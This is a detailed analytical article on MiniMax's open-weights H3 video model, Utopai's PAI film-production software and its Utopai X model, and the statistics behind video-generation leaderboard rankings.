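At 768p, a studio can afford the computation. According to MiniMax's guide, a five-second clip takes 75 seconds to generate on four Nvidia H200 processors. At that rate, eight H200s could generate ten takes each of a thousand shots of about that length for a film in a little over four days. The estimate excludes reference material, which lengthens the sequence, and a director may well want far more than ten takes. Even so, the work would require a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a base model.

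### How good H3 was in August 2026

When MiniMax released H3's weights, Artificial Analysis ranked the model first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video. The Decoder reported that this was the first time an open-weights model had topped one of Artificial Analysis's video rankings. ByteDance released its closed Seedance 2.5 model the same day, which soon added a competitor to the rankings. MiniMax advertised its 2K video at less than a third of the price of "mainstream models", which it did not name.

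These rankings may overstate the quality of the downloadable version. Artificial Analysis probably tested MiniMax's hosted service, since the model was newly launched. If so, viewers probably saw clips made with Context-IR and perhaps also the 2K stage.

Shi and Shi tested a setup closer to what a small studio could run in-house. They reduced the weights to eight bits each and ran the model unattended on a Mac mini for 26 hours. It generated 17 clips of 15 seconds, and each full-resolution clip took nearly two hours. One of the researchers scored the clips out of five without seeing the prompts. The averages were 3.12 for structure, 3.18 for consistency over time and 2.94 for freedom from visible flaws. A frisbee jumped between a dog's mouth and the air, backgrounds drifted, and lettering was often illegible.

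The fashion clips did worst on consistency. Six of the eight contained an abrupt cut, and in five of those it came at the same frame, about 10.3 seconds in. The light, the clothes or even the person changed across the cut. That is a serious fault for film work, but 17 clips and one reviewer are a small sample, and the compressed weights may have contributed. H3 averaged 4.94 out of five for following prompts. It had skipped most of the shot instructions in 虎嗅网's museum test, so the difficulty of the prompt probably matters a great deal.

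Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?*, gave H3 harder tasks in which the prompt left out the crucial fact. In one, H3 is given a picture of three cups made of different materials and must work out from a recording of a fall which one should drop. H3 succeeded in 42 per cent of 517 cases. It did best at continuing a video sensibly, with 56 per cent, and worst when the answer depended on sound, with 27 per cent. The researchers tested no other model, so rivals may do no better. A film-maker using H3 should still spell out anything that matters to the story. If the script implies that Ines has already torn her sleeve, the prompt for the shot needs to mention the tear.

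MiniMax acknowledged some of these limits in its launch post, which lists better understanding of mixed inputs, a larger model and finer visual detail as priorities for the next version.

### What a studio can and cannot change

A film company that starts from H3 can spend its money on making the model better at film rather than on training a base model. Competitors can download the same weights, so any advantage has to come from the company's footage, its judgement about good shots and the software around the model.

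The cheapest way to alter the model is an adapter. Suppose one of H3's layers multiplies its input by a table of numbers, W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer uses

W′ = W + BA

H3 represents each token inside the transformer with 5,376 numbers. A square table of that width has 28.9 million entries. If B and A are 128 entries wide on their narrow side, a common choice for H3 adapters, they have 1.4 million entries together, about five per cent as many. A studio could train one adapter for night scenes and another for a particular actor, and switch between them without storing a second copy of H3. The studio can also change W directly, which takes more computing resources but allows larger changes.

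Within about a day of H3's release, ka1029 announced a training program of about 150 lines in *No official trainer?*, a post on H3's download page. The announcement included a warning about conventions that quietly ruin training if a programmer gets them wrong, such as which end of the scale means noise. Pika, an American video company, later made its own version, Pika H3 Flex, with two adapters that let H3 finish a clip in six steps, according to SGLang's *MiniMax H3* guide. Utopai was one of several companies to build on H3.

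Xi and colleagues replaced part of H3's attention with a method that needs less computation. They trained their version on 10,015 clips, about 40 hours of video, and kept its quality close to the original's on most of their measures. After a second round of training to reduce the number of steps, it ran 14.5 times as fast as the original. Even a small studio could assemble 40 hours of footage, but that may not be enough to teach a new style, since Xi and colleagues were training their model to imitate the original.

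Outsiders have also worked around some of what MiniMax withheld. In *Spark-H3*, Tang, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote their own sparse attention, which needs no training. It compares a fifth of the groups of tokens exactly and approximates the rest. Generation runs 2.26 times as fast, and the clips stay fairly close to the originals. To get higher quality with little computation, Li and colleagues made a small, quick draft with H3 and passed it to another open model, LTX-2.5, to add detail. Their final picture was only 1,344 by 768 pixels, so this doesn't replace the 2K stage, although a studio could try the same approach at a larger size.

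Users on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, soon asked MiniMax for the training recipe and an undistilled version of the model. One person replying to ka1029 wondered whether further training would make a distilled model blurry, but nobody in the thread answered. A studio can test for this, but it can't recover the model as it was before distillation. It also can't remove what H3 learned from MiniMax's original training data. MiniMax has described the kinds of data it used but hasn't listed the sources. That omission is relevant to Utopai's promises about licensed training, and is a separate issue from H3's licence terms and a lawsuit against MiniMax.

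A studio can't retrain Context-IR or the 2K stage either. It can pay to use them, but that means sending unreleased footage to MiniMax's servers and accepting any changes MiniMax makes to the service mid-production. Losing Context-IR may matter least to a film company, because it can write its own descriptions from the film's production context, while MiniMax's service works only from what a user uploads for one clip.

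## How the new PAI organises a film production, September 2026

Utopai built PAI to hold the facts a film company needs when it writes its own descriptions for a video model. The canvas and the creative agent date from PAI 2.0, which TV Technology covered in June, and the September version uses Utopai X as their underlying model. Much of the detail here comes from Utopai Studios' product page, *Production Assistive Intelligence*, as it stood in late November 2026. The page is a good source for what PAI offers, but not for how well it works.

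In one scene, Ines, the detective in the grey coat from the earlier example, meets a witness on a quay at dusk. They argue, she tears her sleeve on a crane hook, and the witness walks off.

### One scene from script to edit

The director uploads the screenplay, and PAI's agent divides it into scenes, lists the characters, locations and props, and drafts a shot list. Scenes are fairly easy to find because each has a heading, such as "EXT. QUAY – DUSK". Shots are harder because most screenplays leave them to the director. For a scene on the quay, the agent might propose a wide view, a close-up of each speaker and a detail shot of a hook. After the director corrects the breakdown, PAI stores it and lays it out on a canvas. Cards for the characters and places connect to the shots that use them. A big production can nest canvases, with a separate one for each scene.

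Mistakes at this stage carry over into later ones. If the script calls the same woman "INES" in one scene and "DETECTIVE" in the next, a program that fails to match the names will create two characters with two faces. FinalBit (2026), which makes a rival tool for preparing shoots, rebuilt its character matching because variants of a name could create duplicate cast entries and inflate the budget. Utopai lets directors fix the breakdown but gives no figure for how often they need to.

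The agent next generates candidate designs for Ines's face, her coat, the witness and the quay, and the director picks from them. The chosen references go into a Production Library, according to 爱范儿's *全球最大独立 AI 原生影视公司，要打造AI 版 Disney* (2026). The agent then selects the relevant ones for each shot, which Utopai calls reference routing. The selection matters because a video model accepts only a few references. H3 takes at most nine images, and Utopai X probably has a similar limit. Three views of each face, one picture of each costume and one of the quay would fill all nine places, leaving none for the hook. For the close-up of the tear, the agent should drop both faces and send several views of the sleeve.

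The director then decides the framing, camera movement and action of each shot. According to *10亿美金估值！好莱坞老炮为何集体投奔这家“AI原生影视公司”？* (复制人写手, 2026), the agent links the script's elements to spatial relations as well as pictures. If these relations are positions in a 3D scene, like the ones Cybever used, they would keep the witness on the correct side of the crane after a cut. They could also be just a sentence in the prompt.

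To generate a take, the agent sends the plan and the references to a video model. This can be Utopai X or one of the models that PAI's price list calls only "Standard" and "Pro", which go down to 480p. Utopai X runs only at 1080p and uses about ten times as many credits per second as the cheapest draft. A director can save credits by using 480p drafts to decide on the staging, but a different model won't reproduce the performance in a draft.

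PAI links every take to its shot and keeps a ledger of all generations, which a studio can later use to show where a picture came from. Shen says Utopai throws out plenty of takes. The director compares two takes by dragging a slider across the image, reads colleagues' comments and approves one. Once PAI has stored the approval, later shots can refer to the approved take even if there are newer ones. But Utopai lists the review and approval workflow, along with team collaboration, only under its Enterprise plan, so a director on a cheaper subscription may have to track approvals some other way.

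Now the director wants the coat green. Utopai Studios' *Introducing PAI Pro*, an earlier post about the command-line version, describes the project as a directed graph, which is a set of items joined by arrows. An arrow from the coat to a shot could mean that the shot uses the coat, and an arrow from the shot to a scene that the scene contains the shot. When the coat changes, the items to check are

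S(coat) = { x : some path of arrows leads from the coat to x }

A program can find them almost instantly, even in a film with thousands of shots. It will find the shot in which the coat hangs over a chair, as long as the agent or a person drew the arrow. It will miss the reflection in the tram window if the breakdown left that out, and the line about "the woman in grey" unless the graph covers dialogue too. Anything missing from the breakdown will also be missing from the graph, so the director has a reason to check the breakdown carefully at the start.

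Utopai's claims about the next step have varied. In *What Makes PAI Different From Other AI Filmmaking Tools*, a post from just before PAI 2.0, Utopai Studios promised a system that "propagates updates across every relevant frame". 复制人写手 goes further and says PAI works out whether a change to one shot will break the continuity of later scenes. On the current product page, Utopai promises only to prevent designs and later shots from "drifting apart". It has not explained whether PAI regenerates all thirty shots, lists them for the director, or simply supplies the new coat the next time someone opens one. This matters because automatic regeneration could destroy performances that the director had already approved.

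When the scene is ready, the director arranges the takes on PAI's timeline and exports the rough cut to Premiere Pro or DaVinci Resolve for finishing. PAI also exports 4K video, but Utopai's price list includes 4K upscaling as a separate step and no video model above 1080p, so the 4K video is almost certainly upscaled. Utopai had not made clear whether it was when it launched PAI in March.

A rough cut normally moves between programs as a file that lists the clips and where each starts and ends. Such a file has no standard place to record that the sleeve tears in this scene, or why the director chose take four. Beier (2026) similarly argues in *Adobe MAX 2026* that the handover tests Adobe's new AI tools better than a demonstration does. Utopai describes a way to move work from PAI to Premiere, but not back. If the editor moves the quay scene into a flashback, someone probably has to update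 PAI by hand to keep its record consistent with the film.

### Skills, memory and evaluation

机器之心 lists three engineering aims behind the new PAI: an agent with production skills, a memory of each creator's choices, and automated evaluation of the results. There is good evidence for the skills, mixed evidence for the memory, and little evidence for the evaluation.

A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The agent starts with a short description of each skill. When the director asks for a scene breakdown, the agent opens the matching skill, which might tell it to list the speaking characters, then the props they touch, and to save the result in a fixed format. A skill can also specify which tools to call, such as an image generator. Skills don't change the parameters of the language model that runs the agent. They give the model a written procedure,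 which makes its work more consistent than if it had to improvise one, though it can still follow the procedure badly.

*Introducing PAI Pro* describes two layers of skills. The upper layer manages the script, the canvas and the graph. If a user mentions "shot 3", the agent can look up which shot that is. Below it are narrow skills that each produce one kind of item, such as a character picture, a clip or a voice. Utopai can add a skill for colour grading or music later without redesigning the rest. Users can install and test this version, unlike most of what Utopai has announced.

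Memory takes more explaining. A language model retains nothing between requests, so an agent's "memory" is a store of notes and files. Before each request, a program searches the store and copies the relevant parts into the model's input. Where exact records exist, the search is simple: shot 42 uses coat version 3. For vaguer questions, many systems turn each note into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then retrieve the notes whose vectors are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness between vectors a and b is

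cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. It measures whether two texts are about the same thing, and a film-maker needs more than that. "Ines wears the grey coat" and "Ines wears the green coat" would both score highly for a question about her coat. The store also has to record that the second note replaced the first.

The product page shows in some detail how PAI keeps a single film's assets, take history and approvals. Accounts conflict on whether it also remembers a director's taste from one film to the next. 机器之心 describes a system that accumulates a director's aesthetic preferences and the team's past decisions. 复制人写手, in an article published the same day, calls remembering the director's taste a longer-term direction. Both articles are favourable to Utopai, so neither publication had a reason to play the feature down. Most likely, PAI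 now stores the decisions made within a project, and the memory for taste is partly or wholly a plan.

Taste is also hard to infer. If the director rejects three low-angle shots of Ines, the angle may be wrong, or Ines's hands may have looked wrong in all three. An agent that wrongly attributes the rejections to the angle will stop offering low angles, and the director may never notice.

机器之心 reports that Utopai wants its evaluation to help choose between models and skills, detect declines in quality and measure how well the results match what the creator intended. Automated evaluation usually means that a second model scores the first one's work. Mistral, the French AI company, sells automatic "judges" of this kind. Developers often run the same tasks after every change to a system to check whether scores have dropped. They can also use a judge to screen results before a person sees them.

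Programs are good at spotting some faults, such as a coat that is a different shade in a new take than in the approved picture. Suppose that 50 of a film's 1,000 shots contain a continuity error, and that a checker catches 90 per cent of the errors but also flags 10 per cent of the good shots. It would flag 140 shots, of which 45 contain errors and 95 are false alarms. A person could then review 140 shots instead of 1,000, but somebody would still have to find the other five errors.

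The quality of a take is much harder to score. Utopai conceded in its post before PAI 2.0 that what makes a shot feel right is "subjective and not programmatically verifiable", so developers can't simply train against a fixed benchmark. Even so, Utopai Studios' *PAI Code* promises that every frame is "planned, critiqued, and iterated before you see it". That implies an automatic critic, but Utopai doesn't specify what it checks or how often directors agree with it. On the main product page, people do all the reviewing with the slider, comments and approvals, and there is no automatic score.

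### PAI from the command line

PAI Code, which Utopai first released as PAI Pro, lets a general programming agent operate PAI's tools. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Utopai aims it at technical artists, who build a studio's software pipeline.

The user needs a paid Claude Code or Codex account, the programming tools Git and Docker, and a prepaid key for Utopai's generation service. They paste an instruction into the agent, which downloads and installs the software. The first start takes five to ten minutes. The user then types requests in one panel and sees the results on a canvas in the browser. PAI Code has three main skills: pai-image makes characters, places and keyframes, pai-video makes the clips, and pai-flow connects them on the canvas. As a first test, Utopai suggests generating a single still of a weathered noir detective, which is a sensible way to check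 the installation but can't test continuity.

Claude or an OpenAI model reads the script and plans the work, while Utopai supplies the skills, the canvas and the image, video and voice services. According to Utopai Studios' *PAI-Pro*, the project's introductory file for programmers, the agent works with project files on the user's own machine. It also "stages" each paid generation, apparently so that the user can check the request before spending money on it. Without this check, an agent that misread an instruction could order many wrong clips at once. Users can also connect other providers with their own keys.

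The software's licence covers personal use, non-commercial research and a company's internal use, but commercial use of the skills requires a separate agreement with Utopai. The price list for PAI Code does not mention Utopai X, and the video prices it listed in December were the same as in June, before MiniMax released H3. People who use PAI from the command line may well be getting a different model from the one in the ranking.

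Utopai's main example of the tool in use is *Chloe vs. History*, an AI series about historical events. The series has more than 600,000 followers, and the company says it was made with PAI Pro. It is better evidence than a demonstration because its makers had to release it to an audience repeatedly. But a series of online videos needs much less continuity than a feature film, which has to match hundreds of adjacent shots.

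Other companies offer similar access. PixVerse, a rival video service, has its own command-line tool for generating images, video, voice and music, and other programs can read its output. Any advantage PAI Code has lies in its skills and project graph.

### Whether rivals can copy it

Utopai's commercial case depends on that advantage lasting. Before PAI 2.0, the company argued that video generation was becoming a commodity because new models keep arriving and competitors can buy access to the same ones. It said the value was therefore moving to the software that makes those models usable for long stories. Utopai also runs a studio, so it learns things from its productions that other software companies don't, and each film should make PAI better for the next. Utopai Studios adds that its film-makers help set PAI's priorities. 机器之心 calls this a data flywheel and counts more than 20 projects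 that contribute to it.

The argument has some substance. Each shot leaves behind a plan, a set of references, several takes, comments and a choice. If a director makes ten takes of each of a thousand shots and keeps one take per shot, the film yields 9,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected clip. Such pairs are used for post-training on human preferences, and these come from professionals working on real scenes and can't be downloaded by outsiders.

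But the pairs are noisy. A director may prefer take four because Ines turns her head at the right moment for the next cut, which doesn't make it better in general. The right choices also differ between an epic and a children's cartoon. Customers can keep control of their data by choosing a private installation, so some of the largest users may contribute nothing. Utopai has learned from making films with PAI, but none of the five films and series on its website had come out by early December 2026, so it could not yet tell from audiences whether the choices were right.

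Utopai also weakened its own argument in September. In the spring it had described PAI as model-agnostic, a layer above the video models that didn't need to compete with them. Four months later it launched a video model and led its publicity with the ranking. Utopai evidently thought customers cared about having a better generator. A company can reasonably offer both a model-agnostic platform and its own model, and PAI still offers other models.

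The most serious objection is that project memory is fairly easy to build. A competitor needs a database, a graph of what depends on what, and an agent that uses both. PAI Code makes this even easier because it runs on agents that anyone can rent, and a capable studio could write its own skills for them.

Adobe has already made good progress towards a similar system. In November 2026 it added video, music and sound generation to Premiere, as Beier reports, and previewed agent workflows that connect to other software through a common protocol. Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant FAQs* describes an agent that sorts footage, reads slates, makes transcripts and assembles a first cut from plain-language instructions. Users can give it the screenplay and production notes as references. *How AI assistants are speeding up post production* (Priestley, 2026) reports that DaVinci Resolve gained assistants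 for repetitive work in October. Utopai sends its footage to these two programs for finishing, so their makers are close to the final decisions about each shot, and PAI may never receive those decisions. However, Adobe's agent starts later in the process than PAI, with existing media, and the FAQ describes nothing like PAI's links between an approved coat and every shot that uses it.

Topview, an AI video company, avoids much of the consistency problem. Its Film Studio, launched in November, starts from footage of real actors and changes what surrounds them (Priestley, 2026, *'World’s First' Hybrid Film Production Platform Debuts*). It can relight a shot, add extras, change the weather, replace a green screen or generate a new camera angle. Users can also select and alter one element of a shot, and Topview says the rest stays the same. Real actors and costumes look the same in every take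 without any software, so a project memory has much less to keep track of. Topview's chief executive, Jensen Wu, also argues that Hollywood's distributors accept this kind of film more readily than one made entirely with AI. However, the production has to pay for actors, costumes and shooting days. New camera angles also bring back the consistency problem, because the model has to invent whatever the original camera didn't record.

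Nobody can say which of these systems keeps a long film most consistent, because no benchmark in common use covers a whole feature. Utopai's launch relied on a ranking of single clips. Benchmarks for multi-shot video typically take short generated stories and use image-recognition networks to score how closely a character resembles the reference picture in each shot. A system could do well on such a test and still show Ines's sleeve torn in one shot and intact in the next.

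Hands-on reports don't fill the gap either. In *From Screenplay to Cinema*, Tardif describes using an early version to go from script to characters, storyboard and finished sequence in one interface, but Utopai republished the article on its own site and has since rebuilt the product. PJ Ace's short film used PAI 2.0. A proper comparison would give several teams the same script, time limit and list of late changes. Script supervisors who didn't know which system each team had used would then count the continuity errors per hundred cuts. A feature-length test would be expensive, but a production company choosing between PAI and its rivals could afford to test a single scene.

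## Utopai X and its second place in blind viewer tests, September 2026

Utopai made Utopai X from H3 in less than two months. MiniMax published H3's weights on 3 August 2026, and by 30 September Utopai X was second in Artificial Analysis's ranking for text-to-video with audio. Training took only part of those 58 days, because Artificial Analysis also had to generate clips and collect votes.

钛媒体's critical article of 7 October, *谁在捧杀Utopai X？* (roughly, "Who is overpraising Utopai X?"), says Utopai tried to improve film-like movement, camera work, lighting, materials and how well the sound matches the picture. Mo adds reflections and caustics, the bright patterns that light makes after passing through water or glass. Mo also repeats the company's account of learning from its own productions, but that account doesn't establish what went into this model.

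Utopai has not disclosed how many clips it trained on, where they came from or who judged them. It also has not said whether it changed all of H3's parameters or trained an adapter. 钛媒体 notes that the computing budget is also unpublished and guesses that the work cost at least about a million dollars. It could have cost much less, since Xi and colleagues altered H3 with about 40 hours of video.

It is also unclear how Utopai X produces 1080p video, the only resolution PAI offers for it. The public part of H3 generates 768p video, which has half as many pixels, and MiniMax has not released the module that enlarges it. Utopai may have trained H3 to work at the larger size, built its own enlarging stage or made a private arrangement with MiniMax. The higher resolution could affect the ranking, because viewers may prefer a sharper picture even if nothing in the scene is better.

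### How to post-train a video model

Fine-tuning uses the same loss as the base model's training but different clips. Much of the work is in describing those clips. Suppose a studio fine-tunes H3 on 5,000 night scenes. If the descriptions mention the darkness, the network learns to link it to those words and gets better at producing night scenes on request. If they leave it out, the network can reduce its error only by making everything darker. H3 learned from descriptions of about 4,000 tokens, so a studio should probably write descriptions of similar length and form.

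Long training on a narrow set of clips also weakens a video model's other abilities. A model trained on enough dialogue scenes may get worse at generating galloping horses. Engineers limit this loss by changing the parameters in small steps, mixing in general footage and stopping early.

With an adapter, the studio can turn the effect of the training up or down. If a layer uses W + αBA, α = 0 gives the original H3, α = 1 gives the full effect, and values in between give a weaker effect. The thin tables B and A can represent only a limited range of changes, so an adapter probably suits a visual style or a particular actor better than a broad improvement in physics.

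Fine-tuning on good clips gives the network no information about what makes a clip bad. Training on human preferences does. People compare two clips, A and B, made from the same prompt, and a separate network learns to give each clip a reward, r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Reinforcement learning then makes the video model more likely to produce clips that earn a high reward. *VABench* (2025), a benchmark for video with sound, credits ByteDance's Seedance with pioneering this approach, which ByteDance used to improve motion.

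*Direct preference optimisation* skips the reward network. Let A now be the chosen clip and B the rejected one. For each clip, the program measures the video model's noise-removal error and subtracts the error that an untouched copy of H3 makes on the same noisy mixture. If D is that difference, training reduces

L = −log σ(β [D(B) − D(A)]),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The model therefore gets better at reconstructing the chosen clip relative to the rejected one. Once it favours the chosen clip by a clear margin, the loss is almost flat and that pair has little further effect. A larger β makes this happen sooner, which keeps the model closer to H3.

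Utopai's productions generate many such pairs, but the company has not said whether it used them here. Training on preferences from general viewers comparing short clips would prepare the model for almost exactly the task that the ranking measures, so its score could rise without the model becoming more useful on a film. Training on directors' preferences would instead favour shots that cut together.

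All of this work is tied to H3, because an adapter is a set of changes to H3's particular weights and doesn't fit a model with different layers. 钛媒体 mentions two research methods, TransFusion and LoRA-X, for carrying such changes over to another model, but expects some of the benefit to be lost. Retraining is simpler. If Utopai kept its clips, descriptions and preference pairs, it can run the training again on the next open model, provided someone releases one. Utopai's first attempt took under two months, so the wait for a new base model may be longer than the training. 钛媒体 counts that wait as a weakness, because ByteDance can improve Seedance continuously. The a16z piece *there is no god tier video model but there is something better* is more optimistic about specialists and sees "a ton of opportunity" in being the best at one use.

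### How the ranking works

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 2.1 of the text-to-video ranking. It has the same prompts as version 2.0, which was in use in September, but a different list of models and revised statistics. A vote happens in four steps:

1. The system picks one of ten uses, such as live-action film or advertising, and one of ten capabilities, such as physics or camera control. It then draws a prompt at random from that combination. The ranking with audio has 1,000 prompts, or about ten per combination.
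2. Two models each supply a clip made from the prompt. The standard clip is a ten-second widescreen video at 1080p and 24 frames a second. A model that can't produce 1080p competes at its highest resolution.
3. An evaluator watches both clips in one player, with headphones, and can switch between them. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names, evens out the loudness and shows short hints about what to look for.
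4. The evaluator chooses one clip after each has played for at least eight seconds.

About one in five comparisons is a check with a widely agreed answer, and Artificial Analysis discards every vote from a session that fails these checks. The public can vote on the site, but only votes from evaluators Artificial Analysis has screened count towards the ranking. 机器之心 describes the voters as an independent worldwide audience. Artificial Analysis says it takes no payment for listing a model or for a favourable result.

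It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the reward formula above. The model assumes that each competitor has a single strength, and that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two strengths. A program finds the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. On the Elo scale, if one model's score is d points above another's, the predicted share of votes for the first is

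P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Only the gaps between scores matter, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one model's score. It sets a version of Kling 3.0, an older model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, at 1000.

Evaluators judge only the finished clips, so the score reflects the whole service rather than the model alone. Artificial Analysis turns on prompt enhancement, in which software expands the user's text, whenever a developer recommends it. Some of the difference between Utopai X and H3 could therefore come from better prompts or a larger video frame, and the rest from post-training.

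### What a 14-point lead is worth

TV Tech reported Utopai's announcement that the model scored 1150, nine points behind the leader. 钛媒体 identifies the leader as Wan 3.0, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gives the scores of the two models just below. The formula turns the gaps into predicted votes:

| Model | Score on 30 September | Gap | Predicted result against Utopai X |
|---|---|---|---|
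| Wan 3.0 | 1159 | 9 ahead | Wan 3.0 preferred 51.3% of the time |
| Utopai X | 1150 | | |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1146 | 4 behind | Utopai X preferred 50.6% of the time |
| MiniMax H3 | 1136 | 14 behind | Utopai X preferred 52.0% of the time |

If Utopai X and H3 each made a clip from the same 1,000 prompts, viewers would be expected to prefer Utopai X's clip 520 times and H3's 480 times. The difference between second place and fourth is hard to notice in any one pair of clips.

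It is also hard to measure. For a preference share p, the number of direct votes that gives a 95 per cent margin of error of m is

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / m²

If a model wins 52 per cent of direct votes, a margin of error of two percentage points requires about 2,400 votes. The range is then 50 to 54 per cent, which still just includes a tie. Shrinking the margin to the size of Utopai X's four-point lead over Seedance 2.5 would take about 29,000 direct votes.

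The ranking also uses indirect comparisons, so if Utopai X beats Kling more often than H3 does, that counts as evidence that Utopai X is better than H3. Artificial Analysis publishes a 95 per cent interval for each score, but the launch coverage gave Utopai X's score without an interval or a vote count. Other models' intervals suggest how wide it is likely to be. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* listed H3 at plus or minus 13 points after 8,225 votes, and Pika H3 Flex at plus or minus 14 after 5,136.

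Part of each interval comes from uncertainty about Kling's strength, which largely cancels out when comparing two other models because it affects both their scores alike. If Utopai X and H3 had about 5,000 votes each, the margin of error on the gap between them would be roughly 14 points or a little more, which is about as large as Utopai X's lead. Utopai X was probably slightly better than H3 at what the evaluators voted on, but it could easily have been behind Seedance 2.5 or ahead of Wan 3.0.

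Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals treat every vote as independent and will be slightly too narrow if votes on the same prompt or from the same person are correlated. Such votes probably are correlated. If H3 has one clip for each of the 1,000 prompts, its 8,225 votes average about eight per clip, and a clip that happens to turn out badly can lose all eight.

Artificial Analysis treats gaps of this size with caution in its own tables. Its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, the late-October ranking for animating a still picture, puts the top six models within 15 points of one another, with intervals of 15 to 17 points either way. The table lists first place as a plausible position for all six. H3 Max, a version of H3 by the American company fal, ranked sixth, after leading the category earlier that month.

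*AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide on a video vendor's site, advises readers to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as tied. That may be good advice for someone choosing a subscription, but it confuses small gaps with uncertain ones. In late November, H3 was 35 points ahead of Pika H3 Flex and their intervals did not overlap, so the gap is almost certainly real, even though viewers prefer H3 only about 55 per cent of the time. Pika H3 Flex costs less than half as much per minute.

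### Physics, sound and the other categories

Artificial Analysis also ranks models separately on the prompts for each capability. According to 机器之心, Utopai X was first in physics and in audio synchronisation, second in lighting and materials and in camera control, and ahead of H3 in seven of the ten categories.

The two first places fit what Utopai says it worked on. The physics prompts cover falling objects, breaking materials, heat and optics, so work on reflections and caustics could help with them. Audio synchronisation covers sound effects, music, and sounds on and off screen. 机器之心 adds the rhythm of dialogue to that list, but Artificial Analysis ranks dialogue and lip sync separately, so the first place in audio synchronisation doesn't measure how well Utopai X's characters speak.

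机器之心 also claims that Utopai X beat H3 by a wide margin in all seven categories. The overall scores make that unlikely. The ranking samples the ten capabilities evenly, so the overall gap should be close to the average of the ten category gaps. If Utopai X led in seven by an average of 40 points, H3 would have to lead in the other three by an average of about 47 to reduce Utopai X's overall lead to 14. Either most of the seven leads were small or Utopai X did much worse than H3 in at least one of the other three categories.

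Chance also has a larger effect on the results for individual capabilities, because each receives about a tenth of the votes and so has a margin of error about three times as wide. For two models with 5,000 votes each, the gap on one capability would be uncertain by more than 40 points. Even if the two models were equally good at everything, Utopai X would have about a 17 per cent chance of leading on at least seven capabilities. Its first places in physics and sound are better evidence than the count of seven, since it had to beat every other model to get them, but a small lead there could also be due to chance.

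The published results leave out the categories that a film company might care about most, including multi-scene and narrative, which covers keeping a person's identity the same across shots, and spatio-temporal consistency, which covers people who pass behind something and reappear. The coverage reports four high places for Utopai X, but none in these two categories, although TV Tech reported that Utopai advertises "high-level spatial consistency" as one of the model's strengths. The methodology also provides for separate rankings by use, and live-action film is one of the ten uses. If Utopai X did especially well on film prompts, Utopai would have had good reason to advertise it.

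### Why the scores fell after August

Utopai X came second in this ranking in September with a score of 1150, while the leading scores in August were near 1240. Most of the drop came from a new scale. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* fixed ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro at 1000, which put Kling 3.0 Pro at 1093. Pinggy's *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026* (2026) explains that version 2.0 fixed Kling 3.0 Pro at 1000 instead. That change alone would have lowered every score by 93 points, so 1240 would have become 1147.

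A few models appear with scores on both scales, which makes it possible to check this explanation:

| Model | June | June score minus 93 | 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 1093 | 1000 | 1000 (fixed) |
| Kling 3.0 Omni Pro | 1099 | 1006 | 1017 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1211 | 1118 | about 1113 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1094 | 1001 | 965 |

The October figure for Seedance 2.0 comes from its reported seventh place, where the models tied at 1113. The first three rows fit well, but Google's Veo 3.1 fell 36 points more than the new scale can explain, and HappyHorse 1.0, an Alibaba model that had tied with Seedance 2.0 in June, dropped to 14th. Changing the fixed point can't alter the order, so something else must have. The June ranking used public votes, while the later one uses screened evaluators and new, harder prompts.

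Utopai X's 1150 therefore can't be compared with scores from before the change. Seedance 2.0 scored 1211 in June on the older scale, but well below Utopai X on the newer one.

### Google's model and the later rankings

Utopai also claimed to have the highest-ranked model from any US company, which was correct for text-to-video with audio. Its obvious rival was Google, whose Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 was tied for seventh at 1113 in Pinggy's 12 October listing. Utopai X was still second, between Wan 3.0 at 1156 and Seedance 2.5 at 1143, so it led Google's model by at least 30 points, more than the likely margin of error. The closest American competitor may have been H3 Max, also built on H3, but Mo reports that Utopai X outranked it too.

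Utopai X's second place doesn't extend to video generation in general. In the same October list, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 ranked third at animating a picture with audio and first at animating one without audio.

Utopai X's last reported position was second, on 12 October. Artificial Analysis then moved to version 2.1 and removed a few models. On 13 November, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarised a ranking by the technology site MarkTechPost that had an open-weights model in the top three. This was almost certainly H3, because the open models not derived from it were more than 200 points behind. H3 had been fourth a month earlier, so at least one of the three models above it had fallen behind it or left the list. MarkTechPost may have left out Utopai X, because it listed scores beside public API prices and Utopai sells the model only inside PAI.

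By late November, Artificial Analysis's table of open-weights models listed H3 at 1159, up from 1137 in October, with no announced change to the model. Utopai X was not eligible for the table because its weights are not open. Both versions of the table used the same prompts and fixed point, but the list of models, the statistical method and the votes had changed. The 22-point rise was larger than the 14 points that had separated H3 from Utopai X, but it does not show that H3 had overtaken Utopai X, whose score may also have risen.

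### What ten seconds leave out

Ten seconds is long enough for most film shots, but viewers vote on each clip without seeing the shots before and after it. Suppose Utopai X makes two clips of the same detective, and both beat every competitor. If her face is different in each, the director can use only one, but the model will still get an excellent score.

The multi-scene category covers part of this problem because each clip must contain several shots. The model generates those shots together, so the patches that show Ines's face in the first can influence her face in the second. In a film, the model may generate the second shot weeks later, after the director has approved the first. It then has to match the second shot to the first, which it can no longer change.

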